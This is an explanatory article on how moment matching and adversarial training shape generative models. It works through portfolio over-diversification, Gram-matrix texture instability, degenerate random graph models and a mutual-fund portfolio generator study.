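# Moment Matching and Adversarial Training in Generative Models: Unrealistic Solutions That Match the Target Statistics

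## What do moment matching and adversarial training each ask of a generator?

A generative model trains on a collection of real examples, such as photographs or investment portfolios, and produces new ones. Moment matching and adversarial training are two ways to train such a model. In moment matching, the designer picks some averages, computes them on the real data, and adjusts the model until its output has the same averages. In adversarial training, a second model learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the first model learns to make that harder.

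The choice matters because a model can match all the chosen averages and still produce outputs that look nothing like real data. For example, Scholl, Mahfouz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Manage Investment Portfolios beyond Simple Utility Functions* a model of fund managers whose generated portfolios reached roughly the right sensitivity to the stock market by holding far too many stocks.

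### Generators and moments

The generator is the part of the model that produces the output. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it as a function $G_\theta$, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It turns a random seed $Z$, drawn from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, into an output $G_\theta(Z)$. Different seeds give different outputs, so the generator defines a probability distribution $q$ over outputs. The real data come from a distribution $p$, which is known only through a sample. Some generators also take a condition as input, such as the current state of the market, and then $p$ and $q$ are distributions given that condition.

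A generator's seeds have no correct outputs. As Zhao points out, a generated image is good because the generated images as a group behave like real ones, and it doesn't have to match any particular training image. Training therefore has to compare distributions, and the simplest way to do that is to compare their averages.

If a function $f$ turns an output into a number, its average over the real distribution, $E_p[f]$, is a summary statistic, or moment. With $f(x) = x$ the moment is the mean, and with $f(x) = x^2$ it is the mean square. For images, $f$ could be overall brightness or the response of one unit in a network that recognises objects. The corresponding average for the generator, $E_q[f]$, is easy to estimate by averaging $f$ over a batch of generated outputs.

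### The moment-matching loss

For moment matching, the designer writes down a list of functions $f_1, \dots, f_K$ before training starts. The loss, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is the sum of the squared differences:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( E_p[f_k] - E_q[f_k] \right)^2$$

For example, suppose the real data are 2 and 8, each half the time. The mean is 5 and the mean square is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. An untrained generator produces 3 and 5, each half the time, which gives a mean of 4 and a mean square of 17. If the loss includes both statistics, it is 1² + 17² = 290.

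If the list holds only the mean, the loss is 1, and the generator can bring it to zero by adding 1 to each output, which gives 4 and 6. Training then stops. If the list also holds the mean square, the loss for 4 and 6 is still (34 − 26)² = 64, and training keeps pushing them apart until they reach 2 and 8, where the loss is zero. The loss would also be zero for a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 3, which almost never produces exactly 2 or 8.

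### The discriminator game

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) removed the need for a list of statistics to match. Its method, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains a second network, the discriminator $D$, alongside the generator. The discriminator takes an example and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. Training repeats three steps.

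1. Draw a batch of real examples and a batch of random seeds, and run the seeds through the generator.
2. Update the discriminator so that it gives higher probabilities to the real examples and lower ones to the generated examples.
3. Draw fresh seeds and, leaving the discriminator as it is, update the generator so that the discriminator gives its outputs higher probabilities.

In symbols, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

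$$\min_G \max_D \; E_p[\log D(x)] + E_q[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues made one discriminator update for each generator update. They noted that early in training, the generated examples are so obviously wrong that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, where $\log(1 - D)$ is almost flat and gives the generator very little guidance. They instead had the generator increase $\log D$, which gives a much stronger signal early on without changing the end point of the game.

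For any fixed generator, the best discriminator is $D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))$. When $p$ and $q$ are the same, this equals one half everywhere, so the discriminator can only guess.

For the generator that produces 4 and 6, the best discriminator assigns 2 and 8 probability 1 and assigns 4 and 6 probability 0. If the generator produced 2.1 and 7.9 instead, the best discriminator would also assign those outputs probability 0, so classification alone doesn't measure how far off the generator is.

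### The Wasserstein critic and its gradient penalty

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, dealt with this by replacing the classification with a distance. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the smallest average distance the earth must be moved to turn one pile into the other. In their example, each distribution is spread evenly along one of two parallel vertical line segments a distance $\theta$ apart. The Wasserstein distance between them is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original game minimises when the discriminator is perfect, stays at log 2 for every nonzero gap and drops to zero only when the segments coincide.

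Nobody can search through every way of moving the earth, but a standard theorem gives an equivalent formula:

$$W(p, q) = \sup_{\|f\|_{\text{Lip}} \le 1} \; E_p[f] - E_q[f]$$

The function $f$ is the critic. It takes the place of the discriminator, but it outputs a score that can be any real number instead of a probability. The condition under the supremum requires $f$ to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of two inputs may differ by at most the distance between the inputs. Without such a limit, the formula would be useless because scaling up the scores could make the gap arbitrarily large.

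In the example with 4 and 6, an optimal critic is $f(x) = |x - 5|$. It gives the real numbers 2 and 8 a score of 3 and the generated numbers 4 and 6 a score of 1. The gap is 2, which is how far each generated number has to move. For the generator that produces 2.1 and 7.9, the gap is 0.1.

The remaining difficulty is keeping a neural network 1-Lipschitz. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each of the critic's weights to a small interval after every update, but in the same paper they called this "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues trained critics on toy datasets while holding the generated distribution fixed at the real data plus Gaussian noise. The clipped critics were far too simple and ignored the higher moments of the data.

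Their replacement starts from the fact that a differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient has length at most 1 everywhere. They therefore added a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\lambda \, E_{\hat{x}}\left[ \left( \|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1 \right)^2 \right]$$

Each $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and a generated one, and $\lambda$ was 10 in all their experiments. The penalty pulls the gradient's length towards 1 because the ideal critic has slope 1 along the lines that connect each generated point to the real point it should move to. (The critic $|x - 5|$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 5.) The result is usually called WGAN-GP, and Scholl and colleagues used this kind of critic. As Zhao notes, the penalty acts only at the sampled points, while the theorem requires the limit to hold over the whole space. A trained critic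 therefore approximates the Wasserstein distance.

### One form for both methods

The Wasserstein formula contains nothing except differences between $E_p[f]$ and $E_q[f]$, and so does the moment-matching loss. Both are cases of a single expression, the largest gap over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(p, q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left| E_p[f] - E_q[f] \right|$$

For the Wasserstein critic, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions. For moment matching, $\mathcal{F}$ can be the set of all weighted sums $a_1 f_1 + \dots + a_K f_K$ of the listed functions with $a_1^2 + \dots + a_K^2 \le 1$. If $\Delta_k$ is the gap in the $k$-th statistic, the gap for a weighted sum is $a_1 \Delta_1 + \dots + a_K \Delta_K$, which is largest when the coefficients are proportional to the gaps $\Delta_k$. The largest value is $\sqrt{\Delta_1^2 + \dots + \Delta_K^2}$, and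 its square is the moment-matching loss. For the untrained generator above, with gaps of 1 and 17, the largest value is √290, or about 17.

Moment matching also involves a search for the worst function, but it searches only combinations of the functions on the list, and a formula gives the answer. Adversarial training searches a much larger class. No formula gives the best network, so it has to be found by gradient steps while the generator keeps changing. *MMD GAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2017) connects the two methods by interpreting the Wasserstein GAN as matching the first moment of a function learned during training.

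The original GAN doesn't quite fit, because of its logarithms. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, show how to bring it in. For a real example $x$ and a generated example $y$, they rewrite the discriminator's objective as

$$\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(y)) = \left[ \log D(x) - \log D(y) \right] - \log \frac{1}{D(y)(1 - D(y))}$$

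The average of the bracket is the gap in the moment $E[\log D]$. The last term is a residual that depends only on the generated example and never falls below log 4. The discriminator is therefore trained to maximize the gap minus a penalty for extreme outputs. The WGAN-GP objective has the same form, with the gradient penalty in place of the residual. *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs* (Farnia and Tse, 2018) reaches a similar result by a different method. Under certain conditions on the set of available discriminators, that set specifies the moments the generator is trained to match.

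The methods differ in when the functions are chosen. Moment matching fixes them before training. Once the gap between real and generated outputs is zero for every chosen function, the loss and its gradient are also zero, and the generator stops improving even if its output is odd in other respects. In adversarial training, the functions change as the generator learns, because each critic update moves towards a function on which real and generated outputs still differ.

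*Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) notes that the optimised critic's value also bounds the gap between real and generated data in every moment whose function is Lipschitz-continuous. In the example, the value is 2, so no 1-Lipschitz statistic is off by more than 2, although the mean happens to match exactly. This bound is guaranteed only for the best critic among all 1-Lipschitz functions, which a real network may not reach.

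Many methods combine moment matching with adversarial training. For image generators, *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed formula, the Fréchet distance, to compare the means and covariances of image features. But it adds a feature network that trains adversarially, so the statistics that go into the formula change. Scholl and colleagues add a plain moment-matching term to a critic's score.

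### Two levels at which statistics can match

So far, "the distribution" has meant the distribution over outputs. In the portfolio case, each output also contains a distribution, and the two are easy to confuse.

A portfolio is a list of weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that add up to 1, so we can treat them as the probabilities of drawing each stock at random. The portfolio's factor exposure is the average of a stock characteristic under that draw, which makes it a moment of a single portfolio. If 60% of the money is in a stock with a market sensitivity of 0.9 and 40% is in a stock with a sensitivity of 1.4, the market exposure is 0.54 + 0.56 = 1.10.

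Scholl and colleagues use 500 stocks and four standard factors: the overall market, company size, the ratio of book value to market price, and recent price momentum. Their exposure loss is $(\hat{w}^T X - w^T X)^2$, where $w$ holds the real fund's weights, $\hat{w}$ the generated ones, and $X$ the stocks' characteristics. This is the moment-matching loss with $w$ in place of $p$ and $\hat{w}$ in place of $q$, and each generated portfolio has its own target.

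Gao and colleagues pass many generated images through a feature network and compare the mean and covariance of the features over the whole batch with the same statistics for real images, so no individual image has a target. They use samples of 50,000 images for evaluation, where one bizarre picture has a weight of 1/50,000 in the average.

The level at which a statistic is defined limits what it can measure. The Herfindahl index, the sum of a portfolio's squared weights, measures how concentrated the portfolio is. It isn't an exposure, because squaring the weights means it can't be written as the average of a fixed stock characteristic. But it is a function of the whole portfolio, so its average over many portfolios is a moment at the upper level. A critic that takes whole portfolios as input can in principle detect it.

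The fund study works at both levels. Its exposure loss matches statistics within each portfolio, while its critic compares a set of generated portfolios with a set of real ones, using the weights themselves as well as exposures and returns. The image experiments with Fréchet distances and the generators trained on maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that can compare infinitely many moments at once, all work at the upper level.

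One of the two main failures, over-diversification, is visible in a single output: the portfolio spreads its money over far more stocks than real funds hold. The other is mode collapse, where a generator produces only a narrow part of the real variety. Detecting it requires looking at a collection of outputs, because each one may look fine by itself.

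## How can a generator hit every target statistic and still be unrealistic?

To illustrate over-diversification, suppose a market has 500 stocks that differ only in a characteristic $x$, whose values are evenly spaced from −√3 to √3, so $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. A real fund has an exposure of 0.5 to this characteristic, and the generator has to produce a portfolio with the same exposure. The generator's loss is $(\sum_i w_i x_i - 0.5)^2$.

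### Many portfolios have the same exposure

One solution starts from equal weights and tilts each of them slightly:

$$w_i = \frac{1 + 0.5\,x_i}{500}$$

These weights sum to 1 because the values of $x$ sum to 0. The exposure is 0.5 times the variance, or about 0.5. The exact variance is 501/499, so a tilt of 0.498 hits the target exactly. The smallest weight is about 0.03% and the largest about 0.37%. Scholl and colleagues count any weight above 0.01% as a holding, so by their measure this portfolio holds the whole market. Its Herfindahl index is (1 + 0.25)/500 = 0.0025, which means 400 effective holdings.

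Another solution picks 40 stocks whose average $x$ is 0.5 and puts 2.5% of the money in each. Its Herfindahl index is 40 × 0.025² = 0.025, ten times as high. Even two stocks can give a weighted average of 0.5, with 48% of the money in the stock whose $x$ is just below 0.5 and 52% in the one just above it.

| Portfolio | Exposure loss | Largest weight | Herfindahl index | Effective holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
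| Two neighbouring stocks | 0 | 52% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 40 stocks, equal weights | 0 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 40 |
| All 500 stocks, tilted | 0 | 0.37% | 0.0025 | 400 |

It's easy to get from one solution to another. Suppose 1% of the money moves out of a stock with $x = 0.5$, half into a stock with $x = 0.3$ and half into a stock with $x = 0.7$. The weights still add up to 1 and the exposure is the same, but the portfolio may now hold two more stocks. Enough such moves turn a concentrated portfolio into a spread-out one, and the loss stays at zero throughout.

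Using more characteristics doesn't help much. With the four factors in the fund study, a portfolio has to satisfy five equations, one for each exposure and one that makes the weights add up to 1. There are 500 unknown weights, so if the equations are independent, the solutions can still vary in 495 dimensions.

The most concentrated solutions hold about five stocks. To see why, take any solution that holds six or more. Five equations can't pin down six weights, so there is a way to shift money among those stocks that keeps all five equations true. Keep shifting in that direction until one of the weights reaches zero, and the portfolio has one stock fewer. Repeating this brings the number down to five. At the other end, there are solutions that hold all 500 stocks, unless the target is extreme. (In the market with one characteristic, the only way to get an exposure of √3 is to put everything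 in the top stock.)

Most portfolios that match the target are spread across many stocks. A portfolio chosen uniformly at random from those with an exposure of 0.5 in the made-up market will hold roughly 470 stocks above the 0.01% threshold and have about 190 effective holdings. There are an enormous number of portfolios as concentrated as the 40-stock one, but they make up a tiny fraction of the set. Adding a target for the Herfindahl index would exclude the spread-out portfolios but leave 494 dimensions free.

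### Why training may end at a spread-out portfolio

The existence of bad solutions doesn't explain why training would find one. When Scholl and colleagues trained their generator without the critic, it over-diversified. They attribute this to the exposures being easier to reach with many different stocks, but they don't explain why. Elementary algebra suggests several possible reasons, but the study has no experiments that would separate them.

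Exposures are linear in the weights, so averaging portfolios also averages their exposures. Suppose ten portfolios each hold 40 stocks, share none, and have an exposure of 0.5. (Their weights must be unequal, because even the 400 stocks with the highest $x$ average only 0.35.) The average of the ten portfolios also has an exposure of 0.5, but it holds 400 stocks, and its Herfindahl index is a tenth of the ten portfolios' mean index. If the market data and the fund's strategy don't determine which of the ten the real manager holds, a good generator would produce one of them at a time. But the exposure loss is zero both for each of the ten and for their average, which no manager holds.

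When individual portfolios miss the target, averaging them can lower the loss. If the target exposure is 0.5, two portfolios with exposures of 0.4 and 0.6 each have a loss of 0.01, while an equal mixture of them has a loss of 0. Because the squared loss is convex, a mixture's loss is never higher than the average loss of the portfolios in it.

Errors also cancel in a large portfolio. An equally weighted portfolio of 40 random stocks typically has an exposure about 0.15 away from the market average of 0, compared with about 0.02 for 400 stocks. A generator that holds 40 stocks therefore has to pick the right ones, and with four exposures it has to get all four right at once. If it holds 400, its choice of stocks matters much less, and a mild tilt toward some of them closes the remaining gap. This explanation is probably the closest to what Scholl and colleagues had in mind.

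The last layer of the network can also matter. A network that has to output positive weights with a sum of 1 often ends in a softmax, which turns one score $s_i$ per stock into a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A network that starts with small parameters gives nearly equal scores, and therefore nearly equal weights. The target exposure of 0.5 is close to this starting point, because scores of $0.525\,x_i$ produce it, and the highest and lowest of these scores differ by only 1.8.

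*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that shows how far this is from a concentrated portfolio. If the highest and lowest of $n$ scores differ by $\delta$, every weight from a standard softmax lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. With 500 stocks, no weight can fall below 0.01% until $\delta$ reaches 3. Holding 40 stocks equally while keeping each of the other 460 below 0.01% requires a $\delta$ of about 5.5.

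A softmax can still produce a gap this large. The paper is about attention in language models, where a softmax sets how much weight each earlier piece of text gets. When the researchers ran Google's Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap averaged 5.7 across its attention heads. Networks presumably learn gaps of this size when something in the training rewards them. The exposure loss doesn't, because it reaches zero at a gap of 1.8. Scholl and colleagues don't name their generator's output layer, so this reason may or may not apply to it.

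A smooth network also tends to give similar stocks similar weights. Neighbouring stocks in the example differ by about 0.007 in $x$. If the score is a function of $x$ alone, holding one stock but not its neighbour requires the score to drop by about 5.5 over that distance, a slope of nearly 800. The tilt that hits the target has a slope of 0.525. A smooth function could concentrate on the 40 stocks closest to $x = 0.5$, but it could not easily pick 40 stocks scattered across the market.

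The fund study's generator receives its 500 stocks in random order, so it can't identify a company by its place in the list. It also receives each stock's past returns and the fund's previous weights, which it could use to tell two similar stocks apart, but the exposure loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

### Which solution gradient descent reaches

In a simple enough model, it's possible to follow training from start to finish. Treat the 500 weights themselves as the parameters and start with equal weights, so that the exposure is 0. For stock $i$, the gradient of the loss is

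$$2\left(\sum_j w_j x_j - 0.5\right) x_i$$

The bracket is the same for every stock, so each step adds the same multiple of $x_i$ to the weight of each stock $i$. After any number of steps, the weights have the form $1/500 + c\,x_i$. Training stops when $c$ is about 0.5/500, which gives the tilted portfolio from the table.

It is also the least concentrated portfolio with this exposure. The squared distance between a portfolio and equal weights, $\sum_i (w_i - 1/500)^2$, equals the Herfindahl index minus 1/500. The solution closest to equal weights therefore has the lowest index, and gradient descent moves directly to it.

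Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove that this holds for linear models in general. If many solutions bring a loss like squared error to zero, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to its starting point in Euclidean distance. The step size doesn't matter as long as training converges to zero loss. As in the example, the updates can only move the parameters in directions that appear in the data. Here those directions are the stock characteristics, so anything about the portfolio that the characteristics don't measure stays as it was at the start.

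Plain gradient descent can make weights negative. Exponentiated gradient descent avoids this by multiplying each weight by a factor and then rescaling so that the sum is 1:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{-\eta g x_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta g x_j}}, \qquad g = 2\left(\sum_j w_j x_j - 0.5\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Training starts from equal weights and the factors multiply together, so the weights are always proportional to $e^{\lambda x_i}$ for some number $\lambda$ that grows during training. The exposure reaches 0.5 when $\lambda$ is about 0.525. The resulting weights range from 0.07% to 0.43%, with 396 effective holdings.

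Gunasekar and colleagues show that this procedure always ends at the maximum-entropy solution when it starts from equal weights and reaches zero loss. Entropy, $-\sum_i w_i \log w_i$, measures how evenly the money is spread. It is 6.21 for 500 equal weights, 6.09 for the portfolio that exponentiated gradient descent finds and 3.69 for the 40-stock portfolio. Training therefore leads to the most even portfolio, by this measure, that has the right exposure, although the loss has no term for evenness.

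A softmax with scores of $0.525\,x_i$ gives the same portfolio. Gradient descent on softmax scores differs slightly because it also multiplies each score's update by the stock's current weight, so it generally won't end at exactly the same portfolio. From equal weights, though, its first step goes in the same direction.

The result depends on the starting point. If exponentiated gradient descent starts with equal weights on 40 stocks and zero on the rest, the zeros stay zero because each update multiplies the existing weights. Training then ends at a portfolio of only those 40 stocks, provided they can reach the target. Details of the optimiser can matter too. Gunasekar and colleagues found that some forms of momentum, which carry part of the previous step into the next, lead exponentiated updates to a different solution. Momentum made no difference for plain gradient descent starting from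 zero.

Many other papers find that small starting values lead to sparse solutions (mostly zeros), which seems to be the opposite of over-diversification. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) studies a linear model in which each weight is a product of $L$ parameters, one for each layer of a very simple network. From a small start, gradient descent comes close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to be sparse. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove this for realistic step sizes and show that the steps themselves shift the result somewhat.

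This preference has no effect in a portfolio whose weights are positive and add up to 1, because the sum of their absolute values is 1 for every candidate. Adding the sum-to-one condition to the formula that Bartolomaeus and Rauhut give for very small steps implies that a two-layer network ends at the maximum-entropy solution if all parameters start out equal. With $L > 2$ layers, it ends at the solution with the largest $\sum_i w_i^{2/L}$. Like entropy, this sum is highest when the money is spread evenly. Unequal starting values change the result, because a larger starting weight reduces the penalty for holding a stock.

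It is unclear how much of this carries over to a real generator, whose parameters are the weights of a neural network. The same weights have to produce portfolios for many funds and market states, so changing them to fix one portfolio also changes the others. The linear results do at least show that over-diversification can occur even when the code has no bugs and the optimiser works perfectly.

### Textures with the wrong brightness and contrast

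When the target statistics are exposures, the result is too much spreading. Other statistics leave different properties unconstrained, so the outputs are unrealistic in different ways.

One example is texture synthesis, in which a program gets a picture of a texture, such as a brick wall, and generates more of it. A method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2015 starts with an image of random noise. It runs this image and the example through a network trained to recognise objects, whose units compute numbers called activations at each position in the image. It then adjusts the pixels of the noise image until both images have the same Gram matrices. Each entry of a Gram matrix is the product of two features' activations, summed over all positions. Dividing an entry by the number of positions gives a moment of a single image, computed over positions instead of stocks.

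*Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (Risser, Wilmot and Barnes, 2017) reports that matching Gram matrices often gives unstable results, with brightness and contrast drifting across the image. The paper explains this with a single feature. Suppose that its activation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, everywhere in the example image, so the average of its square is 1/2. If the activation in the generated image is 0 at half of the positions and 1 at the other half, the average of its square is also 1/2. With activation as brightness, the first image is a uniform grey and the second is half black and half white, but both have the same Gram matrix.

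The reason is that the average square combines the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$E[X^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

The grey image has $\mu = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $\sigma = 0$, and the black and white one has $\mu = \sigma = 1/2$. Any other pair with $\mu^2 + \sigma^2 = 1/2$ also matches the target statistic, for example a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.37. The generated image can therefore have a lower mean and higher contrast, or the reverse, and still match the target.

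With several features, the Gram matrix also records how they vary together, which could in principle remove the freedom. Risser and colleagues checked this by looking for linear transformations of the features, plus a shift, that change their variances to chosen values but leave the Gram matrix the same. For $m$ features there are $m(m+1)$ unknowns and $m(m+3)/2$ equations, so 64 features give 4,160 unknowns and 2,144 equations. Having more unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution because the equations are quadratic, so they also tried to solve large numbers of random cases numerically, using every number of features from 1 to 16, as well as 32 and 64, and found a solution every time.

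The problem gets worse as the generated image gets larger. Risser and colleagues point out that papers on neural texture synthesis usually showed outputs about as large as the input, where the problem is harder to notice. Careful tuning for each image can hide much of the problem, but some ghosting remained even in their hand-tuned example. They also found that running the optimisation for longer could make results worse, which they attributed to the mean and variance being free to drift.

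To address this, they also matched the whole histogram of each feature's activations. This distinguishes the two images above, since one histogram has a single bar at 0.71 and the other has bars at 0 and 1. The difference between histograms can't be minimized directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the method computes what the activations would be if they had the right histogram and moves the actual ones towards those values. The full method needed about 700 iterations, while the original was sometimes still unstable after 1,000. Matching histograms alone could break up small structures in the texture, and the best results came from combining them with the Gram matrices.

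### Random graphs that are right only on average

A tilted portfolio itself has the right exposure. But when the statistics are averages over many outputs, the averages can be right even if almost none of the individual outputs are close to them.

This has been a familiar problem in the statistics of social networks since long before neural generators. An exponential random graph model assigns a probability to every possible network, or graph, among a fixed group of people. The probability depends on a few counts, such as the number of edges (pairs of people with a connection) and the number of triangles (three people who are all connected to each other):

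$$P(G) \propto \exp\left(\theta_1 \cdot \text{edges}(G) + \theta_2 \cdot \text{triangles}(G)\right)$$

To fit the model, the statistician looks for values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that make the average counts equal to those in the real network. This is moment matching, with a distribution over graphs in place of a generator. Horvát, Czabarka and Toroczkai (2014), in *Reducing Degeneracy in Maximum Entropy Models of Networks*, describe the problem of finding a distribution with the right averages as "strongly underdetermined", because it has a few equations and one unknown probability for each possible graph. For 34 people there are 2⁵⁶¹ graphs. Choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the equations gives the exponential form.

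SISMID's network modelling course slides, *Model degeneracy* (2025), describe a network of 50 people with 4% of the possible edges and many triangles. A model of edges and triangles, seemingly the natural choice, gets both average counts right at its best-fitting parameters. But its distribution has two separate peaks, and the observed network lies at neither. According to the slides, the model would never produce that network. They attribute the problem to the model itself, not to the theory or the fitting algorithm.

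Mark Handcock, in a paper for the National Research Council's *Dynamic Social Network Modeling and Analysis* (2003), calls a random graph model degenerate if it puts almost all of its probability on a small number of graphs. A common case is a model that produces almost nothing except the empty graph, the complete graph, or both. (Statisticians also use the word more loosely. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) lists several related meanings, including distributions with several distinct peaks and cases where the fitting procedure fails.)

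Horvát and colleagues have a good example with real data, a well-known network of friendships in a karate club. It has 34 members, 78 edges, 45 triangles and 528 two-stars, where a two-star is a pair of edges that share a person. They fitted a model to the edges and two-stars and got this:

| | Edges | Two-stars | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 78 | 528 | 45 |
| Average in the fitted model | 77.8 | 530 | 77.7 |

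The model matches the two counts it was fitted to, within sampling error. The number of triangles, which wasn't part of the fit, is more than 70% too high. Even 78 triangles isn't typical, because the model's distribution again has two peaks, and graphs with either 45 or 78 triangles are rare.

Placing 78 edges among 34 people at random gives about 343 two-stars on average. The karate club has the same numbers of people and edges but 528 two-stars, because its friendships are concentrated on a few popular members. A realistic model would reproduce those members. But the number of two-stars grows roughly with the square of the number of edges, so mixing sparse graphs with a few very dense ones also raises the average. If nine graphs out of ten have 59 random edges and the tenth has 249, the averages are 78 edges and about 529 two-stars, yet none of these graphs looks like the karate club.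 Horvát and colleagues explain that choosing the average number of two-stars amounts to choosing how widely the number of edges varies, and a large enough spread splits the distribution in two.

So maximising entropy can lead to very different failures. In the portfolio example, maximising the entropy of the weights within one portfolio spreads the money over all the stocks. The graph model instead maximises the entropy of a distribution over whole graphs, and most of those graphs can be extreme.

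A generator that matches averages over a batch could fail in the same way. If half of its portfolios have an exposure of 0 and the other half have 1, the average is 0.5. The exposure loss in the fund study rules this out by comparing each generated portfolio with its own target.

Horvát and colleagues also prove when the problem occurs. Let $N(m)$ be the number of graphs with the counts $m$. The fitted model multiplies $N(m)$ by an exponential factor, and the result avoids separate peaks for every choice of parameters exactly when $\log N$ is strictly concave (curves downwards everywhere). Curved relationships between the counts, such as the one between edges and two-stars, tend to violate this condition.

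Their solution is to keep the same data but straighten the relationship between the statistics. When they fitted the karate club using the square root of the number of two-stars, the two peaks disappeared. The averages still matched, at 77.9 edges and 531 two-stars. The average number of triangles fell from 78 to 39.5, much closer to the real 45, and 45 triangles became a likely outcome.

Other researchers restrict the model instead. *DERGMs* (2016) allows only sparse graphs, which removes the dense peak. It builds on a 2011 analysis by Michael Schweinberger, who showed that unstable statistics lead to degeneracy. The triangle count is a typical unstable statistic because it can grow much faster than the number of possible edges. For example, 34 people have 561 possible edges but 5,984 possible triangles. *Assessing variational likelihood estimation in network formation models* uses a "tapered"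 model, which keeps the triangle count and adds terms that prevent degeneracy.

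## What did the mutual-fund experiment find, and what does it show?

Economists who simulate stock markets usually give each artificial investor a utility function, a formula for what the investor wants. Real fund managers balance goals they don't publish, such as limits on trading costs, so it's hard to know what to put in the formula. Scholl and colleagues instead trained a generator directly on portfolios that managers had held.

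The researchers' data come from CRSP, a standard academic database of US mutual funds. A fund qualified if it had at least 12 months of holdings data, reported at least 75% of its holdings by weight, and had at least 75% of its money in the 500 largest US stocks. This left 1,436 funds with over 120,000 portfolio observations. The researchers trained on data from 2010 to 2018, used 2019 for validation, and tested on 2020 to 2024. They describe the funds as actively managed, but their results include a category of S&P 500 index funds, which are designed to hold almost the whole market.

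### How the model works

The first part, the strategy encoder, compresses a fund's behaviour into an eight-number code for the manager's strategy. Its inputs are the stocks' characteristics and past returns, and the fund's weights last month ($w_{t-1}$) and this month ($w_t$). Four of the numbers come from the factor exposures, two from the portfolio's returns, and two from the changes in the weights.

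The second part, the allocator, takes the characteristics, the returns, last month's weights and the strategy code, and outputs this month's portfolio weights. The code already contains some information about the right answer, because $w_t$ is one of the encoder's inputs. Scholl and colleagues found that two of the code's eight numbers correlate with how concentrated the portfolio is. So the task is closer to reconstructing a portfolio from a short summary than to forecasting it.

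The third part is the WGAN-GP critic. It takes this month's weights, exposures and returns, as well as last month's weights and the strategy code. The researchers updated it three times for each generator update.

There is also a market simulator, because early versions trained only on real stocks did badly on new data. It invents markets of 500 stocks whose returns follow the four-factor model plus random noise. The critic therefore makes two comparisons. For the replication loss, it compares real and generated portfolios in the same real market. For the synthetic loss, it compares real portfolios in real markets with generated portfolios in invented markets. The full loss for the generator is

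$$L_G = \lambda_1 L_{\text{replication}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{synthetic}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{exposure}}$$

The last term is the exposure loss. The paper doesn't give the values of the three weights $\lambda$.

### What the researchers compared it with

Three baselines use no neural network. The simplest, zero-trade, repeats last month's portfolio. Random trade adds random changes to last month's portfolio, scaled so that the amount of trading matches the fund's historical rate. Factor-tilt does the same but rejects candidates until it finds one whose exposures are within 10% of the real portfolio's.

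In the fourth comparison, the researchers trained their generator without the critic to see what the critic contributed. Removing part of a system for this purpose is called an ablation.

The experiment used three error measures on the test data. The count error is the difference between the real and generated portfolios in the number of stocks with a weight above 0.01%. The concentration error is the difference in their Herfindahl indices. The turnover error is the difference in $T = \sum_i |w_{i,t} - w_{i,t-1}|$, the amount of trading since last month. All three are absolute differences, so they don't show whether the generated value was too high or too low.

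| Model | Count error | Concentration error | Turnover error | Replication loss | Synthetic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-trade | 23 | 0.0072 | 0.1716 | 0.063 | 0.830 |
| Random trade | 34 | 0.0095 | 0.0415 | 0.068 | 0.831 |
| Factor-tilt | 31 | 0.0064 | 1.2776 | 0.144 | 0.506 |
| Generator alone | 84 | 0.0089 | 0.9232 | 0.201 | 0.263 |
| Generator with critic | 15 | 0.0047 | 0.5451 | 0.061 | 0.236 |

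The count errors are the main evidence that the critic helps. The number of holdings in a generated portfolio was off by an average of 84 without the critic and 15 with it. Scholl and colleagues conclude that "adversarial feedback is essential for realistic portfolio generation". They attribute the larger error to over-diversification, for the reason given in the previous section.

The zero-trade row gives a scale for these numbers. This baseline copies last month's portfolio, so its count error is the change in a fund's number of holdings between observations, which averages 23 stocks. That seems like a lot for a month, and perhaps a few funds with very large changes raise the average. The full model came closer to the current portfolio than the fund's own previous portfolio did, but zero-trade uses no information about the current month, while the full model is given the strategy code.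 The comparison between the two trained models is fairer in this respect, since both use a code.

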